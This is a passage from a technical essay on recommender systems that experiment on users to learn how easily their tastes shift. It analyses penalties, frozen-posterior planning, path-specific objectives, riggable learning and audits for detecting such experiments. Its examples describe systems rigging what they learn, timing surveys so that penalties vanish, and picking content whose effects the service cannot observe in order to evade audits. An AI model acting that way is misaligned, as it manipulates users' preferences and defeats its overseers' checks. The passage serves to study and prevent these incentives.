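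Tang and colleagues propose a rule that selects observations that are informative, resemble the cases the model will later be used on, and are likely to make the two errors cancel. In three simulated tasks (fitting a curve, locating sources of sound and timing blood samples after a dose of a drug), this rule had the lowest error when the model was wrong. In the last two tasks, it also selected the data that least resembled the later cases, so resemblance alone doesn't explain its success. The designer has to choose the rule's settings, and Tang and colleagues say choosing them automatically remains an open problem.

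A film service would find the second requirement hard to meet. The histories that matter for an influence penalty are the ones the future recommender will create, but the service is running its tests partly to decide what that recommender should do. The learners in both papers also seek information for its own sake. A system that weighs information against a penalty would choose different data, and neither paper measures how large the bias would be in that case.

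### Checks and repairs

The simplest check is to compare a model's predictions with what happened. The steady model in the first example predicted about 20 horror picks out of 100, and it would produce 35 or more only about three times in 10,000. The posterior of 99.9% does not show this poor fit, but a direct comparison does. For drug trials, *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* recommends such comparisons, along with repeating the analysis under other models and validating it on independent data.

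For an influence penalty, the comparison should cover recommenders that the model has not seen. A designer can train the model on records from some recommenders and test it on users who had another. Carroll and colleagues did something similar when they simulated 1,000 users under random recommendations, and the simulated users' preferences changed, on average, much as the true ones did. But this was an easy case, because in half of the training records the recommender had shown a random mix 80% of the time. The same network badly underestimated the shift caused by the unpenalised recommender, which pushed users in one direction throughout. A designer should therefore hold out the most forceful recommender in the records for testing. A company may have no records of a recommender as forceful as the one it plans to use, and collecting them would mean running such a recommender on people.

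A check on choices can't reveal a shift that has not yet reached them, so late effects call for long follow-up. Suppose the service waits before tailoring, and a fraction d of easily moved users show their shift during the wait. The rest pass as steady and get all ten tailored sessions. Counting the probe, the true average per user is

−1 + 10 × [0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − d) × (−3)] = 15d − 11

The test's net benefit is 4 if the wait reveals every shift, as in the original example, and −11 if it reveals none. The test does more good than harm only if the wait reveals at least 73% of the people who are easily moved. The designer can't work out this share, d, from the follow-up itself, because people who have not yet reacted look the same as those who never will.

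Another repair makes the system learn more slowly. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η at 0.1, the subscriber's 35 horror picks leave a 34% chance that she is easily moved, compared with 0.1% under the ordinary posterior. Tailoring is worthwhile only below 25%, so the system stays with plain sessions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a stronger reason for tempering. In its simulations, the size of the noise varied while the models assumed it was constant, and the ordinary posterior moved towards more and more complicated models as the amount of data grew. The paper proposes a method, SafeBayes, that learns η from the data and tends to pick small values when the posterior fails to concentrate. SafeBayes gave encouraging results on the same simulated data.

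With a fixed η, tempering only slows the system down. If η is 0.1, for example, 1,000 picks have the effect of 100. Tempering also doesn't help with the delayed effect if the system believes that every easily moved user reacts visibly, because the likelihood of seeing no reaction from such a user is then zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

Assuming more noise works in a similar way. Sloman and colleagues found that raising the assumed standard deviation tenfold removed active learning bias in their curve-fitting task. When they repeated the analysis with the data the learner had chosen under the old assumption, the improvement was almost the same, so it came almost entirely from drawing weaker conclusions rather than from choosing better data. They warn that weaker conclusions are a drawback when the model is nearly right.

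Assuming that readings are noisier gives little protection when they all fail for the same reason. Suppose the system assumes that each reading is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. After three sessions with no visible reaction, it puts the chance that the subscriber is easily moved at 4%. But a delay hides her reaction in all three sessions, so the second and third readings add no evidence.

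Sloman and colleagues also suggest including observations that weren't selected using the model. A film service could choose what to show in some sessions at random, which would give it data from parts of the range that its model rates as uninformative. In the example with a true shift of x², a few months with a moderate share of horror would reveal that the relation isn't a straight line. But these sessions also influence people, and random selection doesn't make delayed effects appear any sooner.

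The designer can also add the missing possibility to the family of models, or penalise the worst shift under any model in a wider set. If the system assigns probability h to an easily moved user's reaction staying hidden until after the last session, the expected value of testing her becomes 4 − 15h. Once h exceeds 27%, the system no longer gains by running the test and goes back to plain sessions. This works only if the designer thought of delayed reactions and gave them enough weight, because nothing the system sees during the eleven visits would make it raise h.

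## Removing the reward for experimenting

A designer who doubts the system's models of its users may not want it to test people at all, and can change how the system plans or what its objective rewards. The running example can be used to check each change. With eleven visits ahead and an even chance that the subscriber is easily moved, a system that plans for learning starts with a tailored session, because this probe has an expected net gain of 4. A change works if it makes the system prefer a plain session without causing some worse behavior, and its main drawback is what steady subscribers lose.

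### Planning as if beliefs were final

The most direct change is frozen-posterior planning, in which the system plans as though its current probabilities were final and so has no reason to run a test. Economists call this anticipated utility, after a 1998 model by David Kreps. *Anticipated utility and rational expectations as approximations of Bayesian decision making* (Cogley and Sargent, 2005) describes decision makers who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but choose as though they will never update them again. In the paper's examples, which concern how people spread spending over time, this approximated full Bayesian planning better than assuming that people already know the probabilities. The result may not apply to a film service, because much of what the service can learn about susceptibility depends on what it shows.

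In the running example, the frozen system gives plain sessions throughout and forgoes the gain of 4. Steady subscribers never get the tailored sessions that suit them, but the system doesn't shift anyone's preferences.

Each plan is frozen, but the system still updates its beliefs and makes a new plan after every visit, so it can learn by accident. Suppose the subscriber spends a week watching horror films that a friend picked, and her choices then return to normal. If the probability that she is easily moved falls from 50% to 20% as a result, a tailored session is worth 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the next plan includes one. The system would do the same for everyone with that history and shift the preferences of one in five. It has no reason to test people, but it still takes any risk whose expected value is positive after the penalty.

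Some common learning methods make a system explore even when it doesn't plan to. Klenske and Hennig mention two of them. One adds a bonus for uncertain options. The other is Thompson sampling, in which the system draws one model from its posterior and acts as if that model were true. Under Thompson sampling, half of new subscribers would get a tailored session on their first visit, and all but about one in 2,000 would have had one by the end of their eleventh visit. A designer who freezes the beliefs in the plan also has to remove these methods.

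Freezing is harder when the system has no explicit beliefs, only a policy trained on simulated users. Such training favours the rule "tailor a user's session once, and continue only if her choices hold steady". The designer can prevent this by drawing a new model of how her preferences change at every step of the simulation. Her reaction to one session is then no guide to her reaction to the next, so the rule has no advantage. But redrawing also distorts the forecast shift, which in the mere-exposure example came out at 65% instead of 45%. The designer can instead keep one model for each run, plan all the sessions in advance, and make a new plan after each real visit. This keeps the forecast correct, but the plan can't respond to anything that happens during the run.

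Under a squared penalty, a frozen system may also become too cautious to learn. Klenske and Hennig's formulas show how quickly this happens as its uncertainty grows. For example, a controller might be one unit from its target, with an estimated response of 0.5, no penalty for pushing and a noise variance of 1. If the variance of its estimate is 1, it pushes by 0.4, and observing the result lowers that variance by 14%. If the variance of its estimate is 100, it pushes by only 0.005, and the variance falls by 0.25%.

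### Shorter horizons

A probe pays off on later visits, so a shorter horizon leaves less of the gain in the plan. If the system counts n visits including the present one, the probe is worth

−1 + (n − 1)/2

which is zero for three visits. A horizon of three or fewer therefore removes the incentive to test a subscriber who has an even chance of being easily moved. With a horizon of three, though, the system still tests anyone whose probability is between 25% and 50%. Only a horizon of one visit leads to the same choices as frozen-posterior planning.

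Many systems discount future visits instead of ignoring those after a cutoff, giving each visit a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. If the visits never end, the probe is worthwhile whenever that fraction is above two thirds.

The number of sessions within a system's planning horizon matters more than the horizon's length in time. If subscribers all share the same susceptibility, the system can test one person at six o'clock and use the result on thousands of others by midnight. The test increases the system's total reward once the result applies to more than two later sessions, so even a one-evening horizon may be far too long.

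Shortening the horizon can also increase influence. According to Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes delayed gains less worthwhile, but it also keeps the system from accounting for delayed costs. Their example is clickbait, which raises engagement today but lowers the user's trust in later recommendations. A recommender with a horizon of one step always chooses it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

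An influence penalty can be delayed in this way. Suppose a shift lasts through all eleven visits and the penalty applies at each. A system that counts all eleven gives a tailored session on the first visit only if the chance of a shift is below 1/44, or about 2%. If it counts only the current visit, it gives the session at any chance up to 25%. The designer can correct this by applying the whole forecast penalty at the time of the session, even though the plan ignores later benefits.

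Even a one-step objective may contain a reward for learning. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) describes a controller that tries to keep a machine at its best operating point without knowing where that point is. It chooses the next input to minimize the expected squared distance from that point, calculated using the beliefs it predicts it will have. Part of this expected distance is the predicted uncertainty about the best point, so the controller explores even though it looks only one step ahead. A designer who shortens the horizon should check that no part of the score depends on the system's later uncertainty.

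### Path-specific objectives

A designer can also keep the long horizon and remove particular effects from the score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for what they call delicate state. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. Their main example is a user's preferences.

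The method first chooses a default action, then works out what course the delicate state would take after it. When it scores another action, it uses this default course in place of the real one:

score of action a = total reward if the system takes a, but the delicate state follows its default course

For a recommender, the default could be random recommendations, a rule for how tastes normally change, or simply the user's present preferences. (The 2021 proposal to reward predicted clicks from a user's original opinions uses the last of these.)

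Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long way earns a reward of 1. A person blocks the short way, but the agent can push the person into the river and then earn 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. The path-specific agent scores every action as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. But if it pushes the person in by accident, because its choices are slightly random, it then takes the short way, making use of a change it had no incentive to cause.

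To see whether this also stops experiments, one can trace the effects of a first tailored session:

first session → her preferences → penalty

first session → her preferences → her choices → later sessions → score

If the training simulation gives her the default preferences everywhere, it blocks both paths. Her simulated choices are then the same whether she is steady or easily moved, so a test reveals nothing. But the penalty has gone too, because the simulation has replaced the shift it measures with zero. Every tailored session now scores 1, and the system gives all eleven to everybody. By the original objective, the average result is

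0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−33) = −11

This is worse than the testing the designer wanted to stop. It doesn't contradict the paper, which distinguishes removing an incentive to influence something from trying not to influence it. But a designer can't simply add the method to an influence penalty.

The designer could leave the first path open and use the default preferences only to generate her choices. The penalty then applies again, and the system prefers plain sessions, as long as it can learn about her reaction only through her preferences. But the service's records may reveal her reaction in other ways. An easily moved person might finish a horror film that a steady one turns off, or read about the director afterwards, before her tastes have changed. If these records reveal her susceptibility just as clearly, the probe is worth 4 again.

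To block this route too, the designer has to treat the system's own records as delicate. Later sessions in the simulation would then respond to the records that plain sessions would have produced.

| What follows its default course in the simulation | Score of a tailored session before any learning | Does the system test? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | Yes |
| Her preferences | 1 | No, but it tailors every session |
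| Her preferences, except in the penalty | −1 | Only if other records reveal her reaction |
| Her preferences, except in the penalty, and the records | −1 | No |

The last version is less restrictive than frozen-posterior planning, because the plan can still allow for whatever the system would learn from plain sessions.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects over several steps. The designer has to make further assumptions and compute the effects in a simulation, so she still needs a model of how preferences change. An error in that model matters less here than it would in a forecast of the shift in preferences. The model may be wrong about how the user's preferences would change by default, but if that default doesn't depend on the system's action, the system still gains nothing by changing them.

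The method protects people only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not chosen to change it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

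### Learning that the system cannot bias

Another approach restricts how the system's actions can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what they should be rewarded for while they act. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor earns 1.

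A learning process is riggable if the agent's choices change what it learns on average. Suppose the child knows that her mother will answer "banker" and her father "doctor". She then chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. She would ask her mother even if doing so lowered her reward by 1 whichever career was right, since she would still get 9 rather than 1.

It is unriggable if no choice changes the average. This would hold if each parent's answer were an independent coin toss. But when the parents disagree, the career still depends on whom she asks, and the agent can exploit this kind of dependence. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. It then loses on purpose, which is much easier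 than winning. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the average stays the same.

Learning is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment that it can't change. If the parents always agree, asking either one just reveals which career is right.

The subscriber's susceptibility fits this last definition as long as it is a fixed trait that no session changes, because the penalty depends on it and the system updates by Bayes' rule. The probe is still worth 4. Uninfluenceable learning prevents the system from steering what it learns about her, but the system can still gain by accepting a loss to learn it.

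Armstrong and colleagues' own experiment shows an agent doing so. In a small grid, each step subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward, and the agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. If it goes straight for the money, it expects a total of 4.9. Going to ask the father first takes two extra steps but raises the expected total to 5.2, because the answer adds 0.5 and the steps subtract only 0.2. The agent asks even in the version where its learning is uninfluenceable. Asking a parent does no harm in the grid, but a tailored session may change the subscriber's tastes.

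The property does prevent a different fault. Suppose the service sets her penalty from a survey of her tastes, and the system chooses when to send it. After a week of plain sessions, the survey will make everyone's tastes look steady. The system could send it then and tailor the ten remaining sessions. It would appear to gain 10 per person, but the true average would be −10. This process is riggable, and the designer can fix it by basing the penalty on susceptibility itself and treating the survey as evidence whose meaning depends on when she answered.

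Armstrong and colleagues also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by having the agent use what it would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to follow the instructions someone would have written and put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write its own message, but this won't change what the envelope would have contained.

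This objective removes the incentive to test in the subscriber example when plain sessions are the default. The system learns nothing from plain sessions, so the objective keeps the average penalty of 2 for each tailored session, whatever the system finds out later. But steady subscribers never get tailored sessions, even if the system discovers by accident that they are steady.

A learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, according to Armstrong and colleagues. For example, a company might raise λ whenever subscribers complain about being influenced. The system would then have a reason to influence people in ways they don't complain about.

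### Charging for information and capping each person's shift

The designer could instead penalize the system for what it learns by shifting people's preferences. One measure of learning is the drop in the entropy of the system's beliefs, in bits. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers provides one bit, so a perfect probe of the subscriber provides one bit and a net gain of 4. A penalty just above 4 per bit would seem to be enough to deter the probe.

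A penalty per bit that just deters a perfect test can still leave a slightly noisier test worthwhile, because bits don't measure how useful an answer is. A test that is right 97% of the time has a net gain of 3.4 before the penalty and reveals only 0.81 bits. At a penalty of 4.1 per bit, the perfect test loses 0.1, but the noisier one still gains about 0.1. Deterring every single test of this kind takes a penalty of about 4.2 per bit. If 1,000 subscribers share the same susceptibility, the penalty has to be at least 4,999 per bit.

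The correct price follows from the value of learning, which Wang and colleagues analyse in their model with one unknown number. Let J be the expected future cost, m the system's estimate and P its variance. For a small reduction in variance, the price that exactly cancels the reward is

∂J/∂P − ½ ∂²J/∂m²

The first term measures how much uncertainty adds to future cost. The second accounts for how learning also moves the estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that a future cost gives no reward for exploring when it satisfies a heat equation, that is, when this price is zero everywhere. When the future cost is m² + 2P, the price is 2 − 1 = 1. The charge then equals the fall in variance and brings the best input in their model back from about 1.2 to 1.

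The right penalty for learning generally depends on the system's beliefs, so a fixed penalty will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. A penalty that is always right leads to the same choices as frozen-posterior planning, but to calculate it the designer has to solve the planning problem that frozen-posterior planning avoids. If the penalty is too high, the system can gain by learning less. It might choose content whose effects the service can't observe, which would shift people's preferences just as much and make an audit harder.

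A hard cap protects the person being tested more directly. It forbids any plan that would shift any user's preferences by more than a set amount under any model with non-negligible probability. Suppose a tailored session shifts an easily moved person's preferences by 1, the cap is 0.5 in total, and the service ignores models that are less than 1% likely. The system then can't tailor a session for a new subscriber, however many other people would benefit from what it learned. With a penalty alone, λ had to be at least 10,002 to protect one test subject among 1,000 similar users.

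The cap limits the size of a test but can still leave the system a reason to run one. Suppose the system can offer a weaker session with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the shift, and each reading is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. Five such sessions would shift an easily moved subscriber by 0.5, which the cap allows. If all five readings are steady, the probability that the subscriber is easily moved is 0.4%, so the cap no longer applies to that model and the system can tailor the six remaining sessions. This plan gains about 0.2 per subscriber, and more if the system stops at the first reading that isn't steady. A designer who wants no tests has to combine the cap with frozen-posterior planning.

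If a million users each have a 0.9% chance of being easily moved, the 1% threshold excludes that possibility for all of them, even though about 9,000 are easily moved. A lower threshold protects more people, but the service must wait for stronger evidence before it tailors anything. Carroll and colleagues consider the strictest version, which requires a person's preferences to change exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this requirement is to do nothing.

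### When selection restores the incentive

Companies repeatedly retrain their models, compare versions and keep those that do best. This process can reward experiments on users even when no version plans to run them.

Suppose two versions of the film service both use frozen-posterior planning. Version A starts with the correct belief that half of subscribers are easily moved, so it always gives plain sessions. Version B starts with the belief that only 20% are, because someone set its prior carelessly. It gives every new subscriber a tailored session, which it values at 0.2, and keeps tailoring only for those who prove steady. Over eleven visits, the penalised score averages 0 for A and 4 for B. The company's product test therefore selects the version with the wrong belief, because that belief makes it run a useful experiment.

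If the company compares versions by engagement alone, A scores 0 and B scores 6. A third version, which assigns probability 1 to everyone being steady, tailors every session and scores 11. Each version's objective still includes the penalty, but the company selects the third version, on which the penalty has no effect.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied outer loops in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using a simulation of recommenders that Farquhar and colleagues reused. Each recommender in a population learns to predict which articles users will click. At intervals, population-based training replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Without a correction, the recommenders gradually encourage predictable users to visit more and to develop even more predictable tastes.

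Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the recommenders to different groups of users at every step, so that a recommender rarely benefits from changes it caused. Farquhar and colleagues object that this weakens the incentive without removing it, because each recommender eventually returns to the same users. In their runs, swapping slowed the drift in preferences at first but led to more drift in the end, apparently because it made the recommenders more accurate. Their own correction changed the score that decides which recommenders get copied, calculating it as if users' preferences had followed a default course. This reduced the drift.

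These results come from simulations, and they concern preference shifts in general rather than systems testing how susceptible users are. The nearest evidence from a real platform is the campaign experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, but it did not test whether repeated selection favours systems that experiment on users.

The designer therefore has to correct the outer loop as well as the system. In the example, a company could score each version only on subscribers that version has never served, using a new group for every visit. Version B would then score −1 each time and lose to A. If subscribers share a susceptibility, the company also has to erase what B learned from earlier groups. Short product tests help for the same reason as short horizons, but they can miss the delayed effects that the company most needs to detect. Carroll and colleagues warn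 that it is often unclear whether a system is truly short-sighted, and retraining is one reason to agree.

### An audit for experiments

An auditor can look for experiments by running the system beside a copy that can't update its beliefs about users' susceptibility. Both start with the same posterior, objective and horizon, and face the same simulated users. If the system gives a new subscriber a tailored session and the copy gives a plain one, the difference comes from the system's ability to learn. The copy scores a tailored session at −1 and a plain one at 0, so the system gives up 1 to get the information.

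*Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) uses a similar comparison. Its reference rule minimises the immediate cost, and the gap between that rule and the optimal policy measures how much of an action is exploration. In the simpler model with one unknown number, the exploratory part of the optimal action is about 0.2, and its immediate cost is 0.2², or about 0.04.

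A short-sighted reference rule works in that setting because only the system's beliefs carry over from one step to the next. With a recommender, the subscriber's preferences carry over too. If the auditor compared the recommender with a copy that planned only one visit ahead, the difference would include any attempt to make the subscriber easier to satisfy, as well as any experimenting. The copy should therefore plan as far ahead as the recommender does. It should also keep tracking the subscriber's current tastes, so that ordinary personalisation isn't counted as experimenting.

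The next check varies the width of the posterior while keeping its mean fixed. In the running example, the auditor can first put all the probability on a subscriber susceptibility of 0.5, then split it evenly between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues mention recent work that uses a similar approach to measure how strongly a controller's policy depends on the variance of its beliefs.

| First session chosen by | Susceptibility certainly 0.5 | Even chance of 0 or 1 |
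|---|---|---|
| Frozen-posterior planning | Plain | Plain |
| Planning that includes learning | Plain | Tailored |
| Path-specific objective that also removes the penalty | Tailored | Tailored |

A tailored session that appears only when the posterior is wide is probably an experiment. With a squared penalty, however, a wide posterior also makes the system more cautious, which reduces the number of tailored sessions, and the auditor has to allow for this. In the earlier calculation, the same widening cut the best number from two a week to one. If a system keeps giving two, its caution and its incentive to gather information may be cancelling out, and only the frozen copy will show this.

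The auditor can then search the real records for sessions that look worse than the alternatives according to the system's own forecasts. Some will be errors, and others may be attempts to shift people towards profitable tastes rather than experiments. Experiments should be most common among new subscribers, stop once the system has a result, and disappear near the end of a subscription, when there is little time left to use what was learned. They may also push similar people in opposite directions. No single sign is conclusive, but together they are hard to explain unless the system is experimenting.

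Many recommenders have no separate posterior that an auditor could freeze or widen. For these systems, the auditor can train a second copy in a simulator that redraws each user's susceptibility at every step. Both copies use a linear penalty so that redrawing doesn't change the average penalty for a session in the running example. Deleting the user's history from the finished system would be less informative, because a policy that has learned to start with a tailored session may keep doing so when it can no longer use the result.

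An audit of one finished system would still miss Version B, because it behaves exactly like its frozen copy on the first visit. The auditor also has to give that copy the correct starting belief, and check whether the versions that won past product tests made more of these early sacrifices than the versions that lost.

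## Learning about users while influencing them less

If a designer removes the system's incentive to experiment, the company may never find out how susceptible its subscribers are or whether the penalty is the right size. The company can instead decide what it needs to know and choose the source of information that influences subscribers least. Using existing records or simulated users doesn't influence subscribers any further. Asking subscribers questions may influence them slightly, and changing their recommendations influences them more, even when the changes are small.

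### Existing records and accidents

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, work out when watching someone's decisions is enough to learn her preferences. In their main example, a doctor treats a patient for a heart attack whenever the probability of one is at least c. The value of c depends on how the doctor weighs needless treatment against a missed heart attack. An observer who knows the probabilities can find c by looking for the point where the decisions switch. The number of decisions this takes is proportional to

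1 / (p_c × ε)

where ε is the error the observer will accept and p_c measures how often cases fall close to the threshold. If every case is obvious, p_c is zero and no amount of data will reveal c.

Similarly, if the subscriber only ever chooses between a film she loves and one she can't stand, her choices show which she prefers but not by how much. The service learns more from close choices. But Laidlaw and Russell assume that preferences stay fixed, so their result helps the service learn what she likes now, but not how her taste changes.

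The service can learn how her taste changes only if its recommendations have varied for reasons unrelated to that taste, which can happen by accident. Suppose a licence expires and the service loses all its horror films in one country for four weeks. Two explanations had fitted the subscriber's earlier records equally well. Either suggestions did nothing, or they sustained a liking for horror that would otherwise fade quickly. When the films return, subscribers in that country should have 81% of their former liking under the first explanation and 32% under the second. Subscribers elsewhere should have 81% under both.

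Economists call this a natural experiment. It works only if tastes in the two countries would otherwise have changed in the same way, and if people didn't watch horror somewhere else. It also measures only the effect of the change that happened, so the effect of a month without horror is a poor guide to the effect of a month of nothing but horror.

### Simulated users

A language model can simulate a subscriber without exposing real people to an experiment. But to calculate an influence penalty, the model has to predict how people change, and recent tests of such predictions have been discouraging.

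*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The researchers matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models then played the person who wrote each post and judged the replies. The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, with an agreement score of 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

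Their error rates imply that GLM-4.7 judged about a third of the replies persuasive and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%, when the true share was half. A designer who used one of these models to estimate susceptibility would get a very different answer from a designer who used the other. The models also agreed with one another much more than with people, so agreement among several models would be little reassurance. (Some of the error may only reflect how hard it is for anyone to predict whether one argument will convince one stranger.)

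In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), Proma, Druckman and colleagues gave 12 open models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people. These people had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. The models changed their ratings more than the people did, and 11 of the 12 moved more towards the group. How much a person changed correlated only weakly with how much the model playing that person changed.

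These profiles contained little detail, but much more detailed ones may not solve the problem. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 about 127,000 characters of information on each participant in two experiments on opt-in and opt-out wording, and the model's estimates of the effects were still substantially biased.

A simulation can also look realistic and still get the effect of an intervention wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that covered 62 countries and 11 interventions. Three small models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points out of 100, against 23 to 24 for the regressions. Their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were about twice as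 large as the regressions', at about 9 points against 4.4. Choosing the prompt that made individual answers most accurate made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. Larger models may do better. Li and Ji recommend using such estimates to choose which ideas to test on people, and a film service could do the same.

Simulated users of recommenders have further problems. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that when simulated users were made to browse more, they also accepted items that didn't match their tastes, and their satisfaction scores rose. A designer could mistake this for a change of taste. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with real purchases and found that the distortion was concentrated among people who did not buy. If simulated subscribers have the same fault, they will misrepresent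 the steady subscribers, who watch a few horror films and lose interest.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), the simulated users' tastes change only because the researchers gave each user a profile that updates after every round of recommendations. This kind of simulation can show the consequences of a rule of preference change, but not whether people follow that rule. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), which compared simulated users with 55 real experiments on food recommendations, lists lasting preference change as something still to add and describes it as especially important for optimising policies that influence users over time.

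### Questions and imagined situations

The service could ask the subscriber every month how much she likes horror. Her answers would help show whether her taste had changed or she was just clicking whatever was at the top of the list. They wouldn't show what caused a change, and she may not know how susceptible she is to influence. Laidlaw and Russell also warn that people find it hard to judge options in the abstract, which can bias their answers.

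A question can suggest its own answer. If a streaming service asks a subscriber whether she has been getting into horror lately, she may start to think of herself as a horror fan. Asking her to rate ten genres, with horror somewhere in the middle, would probably influence her less. The service can measure a question's effect by asking it to a random half of subscribers and comparing what the two halves watch afterwards, although this is another experiment on them.

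A person can also judge situations that have not happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method called ReQueST, which first learns from earlier data how the environment responds to actions. It then makes up sequences of behaviour, asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains several networks to predict the labels. The sequences include some for which the networks' predictions differ, some with very high or very low predicted ratings, and some unlike those the networks were trained on. ReQueST also keeps the sequences realistic enough for a person to understand.

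Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on simulated users. In a navigation task, it learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Agents trained by the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. ReQueST assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed, but a service could adapt the idea by describing a possible future to the subscriber, such as one in which, after two months, she mostly watches horror and finds comedies dull. Her reaction would help the designer choose λ and the baseline.

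Her reaction would not show whether more horror suggestions would lead to that future. To write a realistic description, the service would already need a model of how her preferences change. She could also misjudge that future, like Derek, the would-be poet in Carroll and colleagues' example. For a news service, the sequences that the networks rate worst would describe its most harmful content, which people might be better off not imagining in detail.

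### Random recommendations that hold preferences steady

Sometimes the service has to vary what people see. Dean and Morgenstern show how it can do so at random while keeping a person's preferences close to where they started. In their model, preferences are a direction, and each item she likes turns them a little towards it. If the service picks item q_i with probability α_i, her preferences p change on average according to

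p_next ∝ p + η M p, with M = Σ α_i q_i q_iᵀ

Repeatedly multiplying by the matrix M turns her preferences towards M's dominant eigenvector, the direction that M stretches most. The designer therefore chooses the probabilities so that this direction matches her initial preferences.

Suppose no film matches her taste exactly, but one lies 30 degrees to one side of it and another 30 degrees to the other. She rates both at 0.87. If η is 0.1, the first film turns her taste 2.3 degrees towards it, and the second then brings it back to within about a tenth of a degree of where it began. If the service picks between them at random with equal probability, the shifts cancel out on average. If it shows only the first film, her taste ends up 30 degrees from where it began.

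As well as being balanced, the two films in this symmetrical case have to be within 45 degrees of her taste. If they were 60 degrees from it on either side, M would stretch the direction at right angles to her taste most. Any small drift would then grow, because she would like the film on that side more and turn further towards it. With more films, her taste has to be a weighted combination of them, with most of the weight on films close to it.

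Dean and Morgenstern also assume that each item affects her less than the one before, with a step size of η/(t + s) at time t. If the step size stays constant, her preferences never settle, although a small step size keeps them near the target most of the time. With shrinking steps and a target equal to her initial preferences, the total shortfall from those preferences grows only with the logarithm of time, whereas with a single fixed item it grows in proportion to time. But the proof requires s to be large, and its bound on her distance from the target is uninformative until she has seen roughly 29 times s items.

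The method can go wrong if the rule of change is different. The service might use a film she dislikes to push her taste back towards its starting point, but under the mere-exposure rule that film would pull her the wrong way. (Dean and Morgenstern's guarantee on the total shortfall excludes disliked films.)

The service also learns little about her susceptibility this way, because the mix holds her preferences steady whether η is 0.1 or zero. The two cases differ only in small movements from one film to the next. If η is 0.1, one showing of the first film would raise her rating of a similar film by 0.02, which is hard to detect if her ratings normally vary by 0.2. And small variations near her usual recommendations predict her reaction to very different ones only if her preferences follow what Agarwal and Brown call a locally learnable rule.

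### Why a limit on lost performance is not enough

Conservative exploration is another way to make experiments safer. The system may try something unfamiliar only if a pessimistic estimate of its total score stays at or above a set share of what a trusted baseline would have scored. If the baseline scores 1 point per visit and the share is 90%, the system can fall up to 2 points behind over 20 visits, which allows for two visits that score nothing. At the start it has no such margin, so it has to follow the baseline.

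This rule limits the company's losses, but not how far people's preferences shift. With the mix of two films as the baseline, ratings are about 0.87. A system that shows only the first film also starts at 0.87, and its rating rises to 0.98 after ten showings. It never performs worse than the baseline, so the rule would permit it even with no allowance for losses, even though the user's taste has turned by 25 degrees after 20 showings.

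The allowance can also add up across users. Suppose a system has 1,000 subscribers, each visit is worth 1 under the baseline, and the system may lose 1% of the total. It can then give ten subscribers sessions worth nothing on every visit, and they could be the same ten each time.

A designer could instead apply the rule to the penalised score. In the running example, plain sessions earn zero, so the system never builds up an allowance. A tailored session could score −3, so a pessimistic estimate would rule it out. This protects her, but it depends on including the shift in the score, and the designer still has to decide which susceptibilities are plausible.

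### How many people to move, and how far

If the other sources leave an important question open, the company may have to run an experiment. Suppose it adds horror to one group's lists, leaves another group's lists alone and then compares their tastes. The number of people it needs in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

where d is the shift in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's tastes normally differ. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a shift when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

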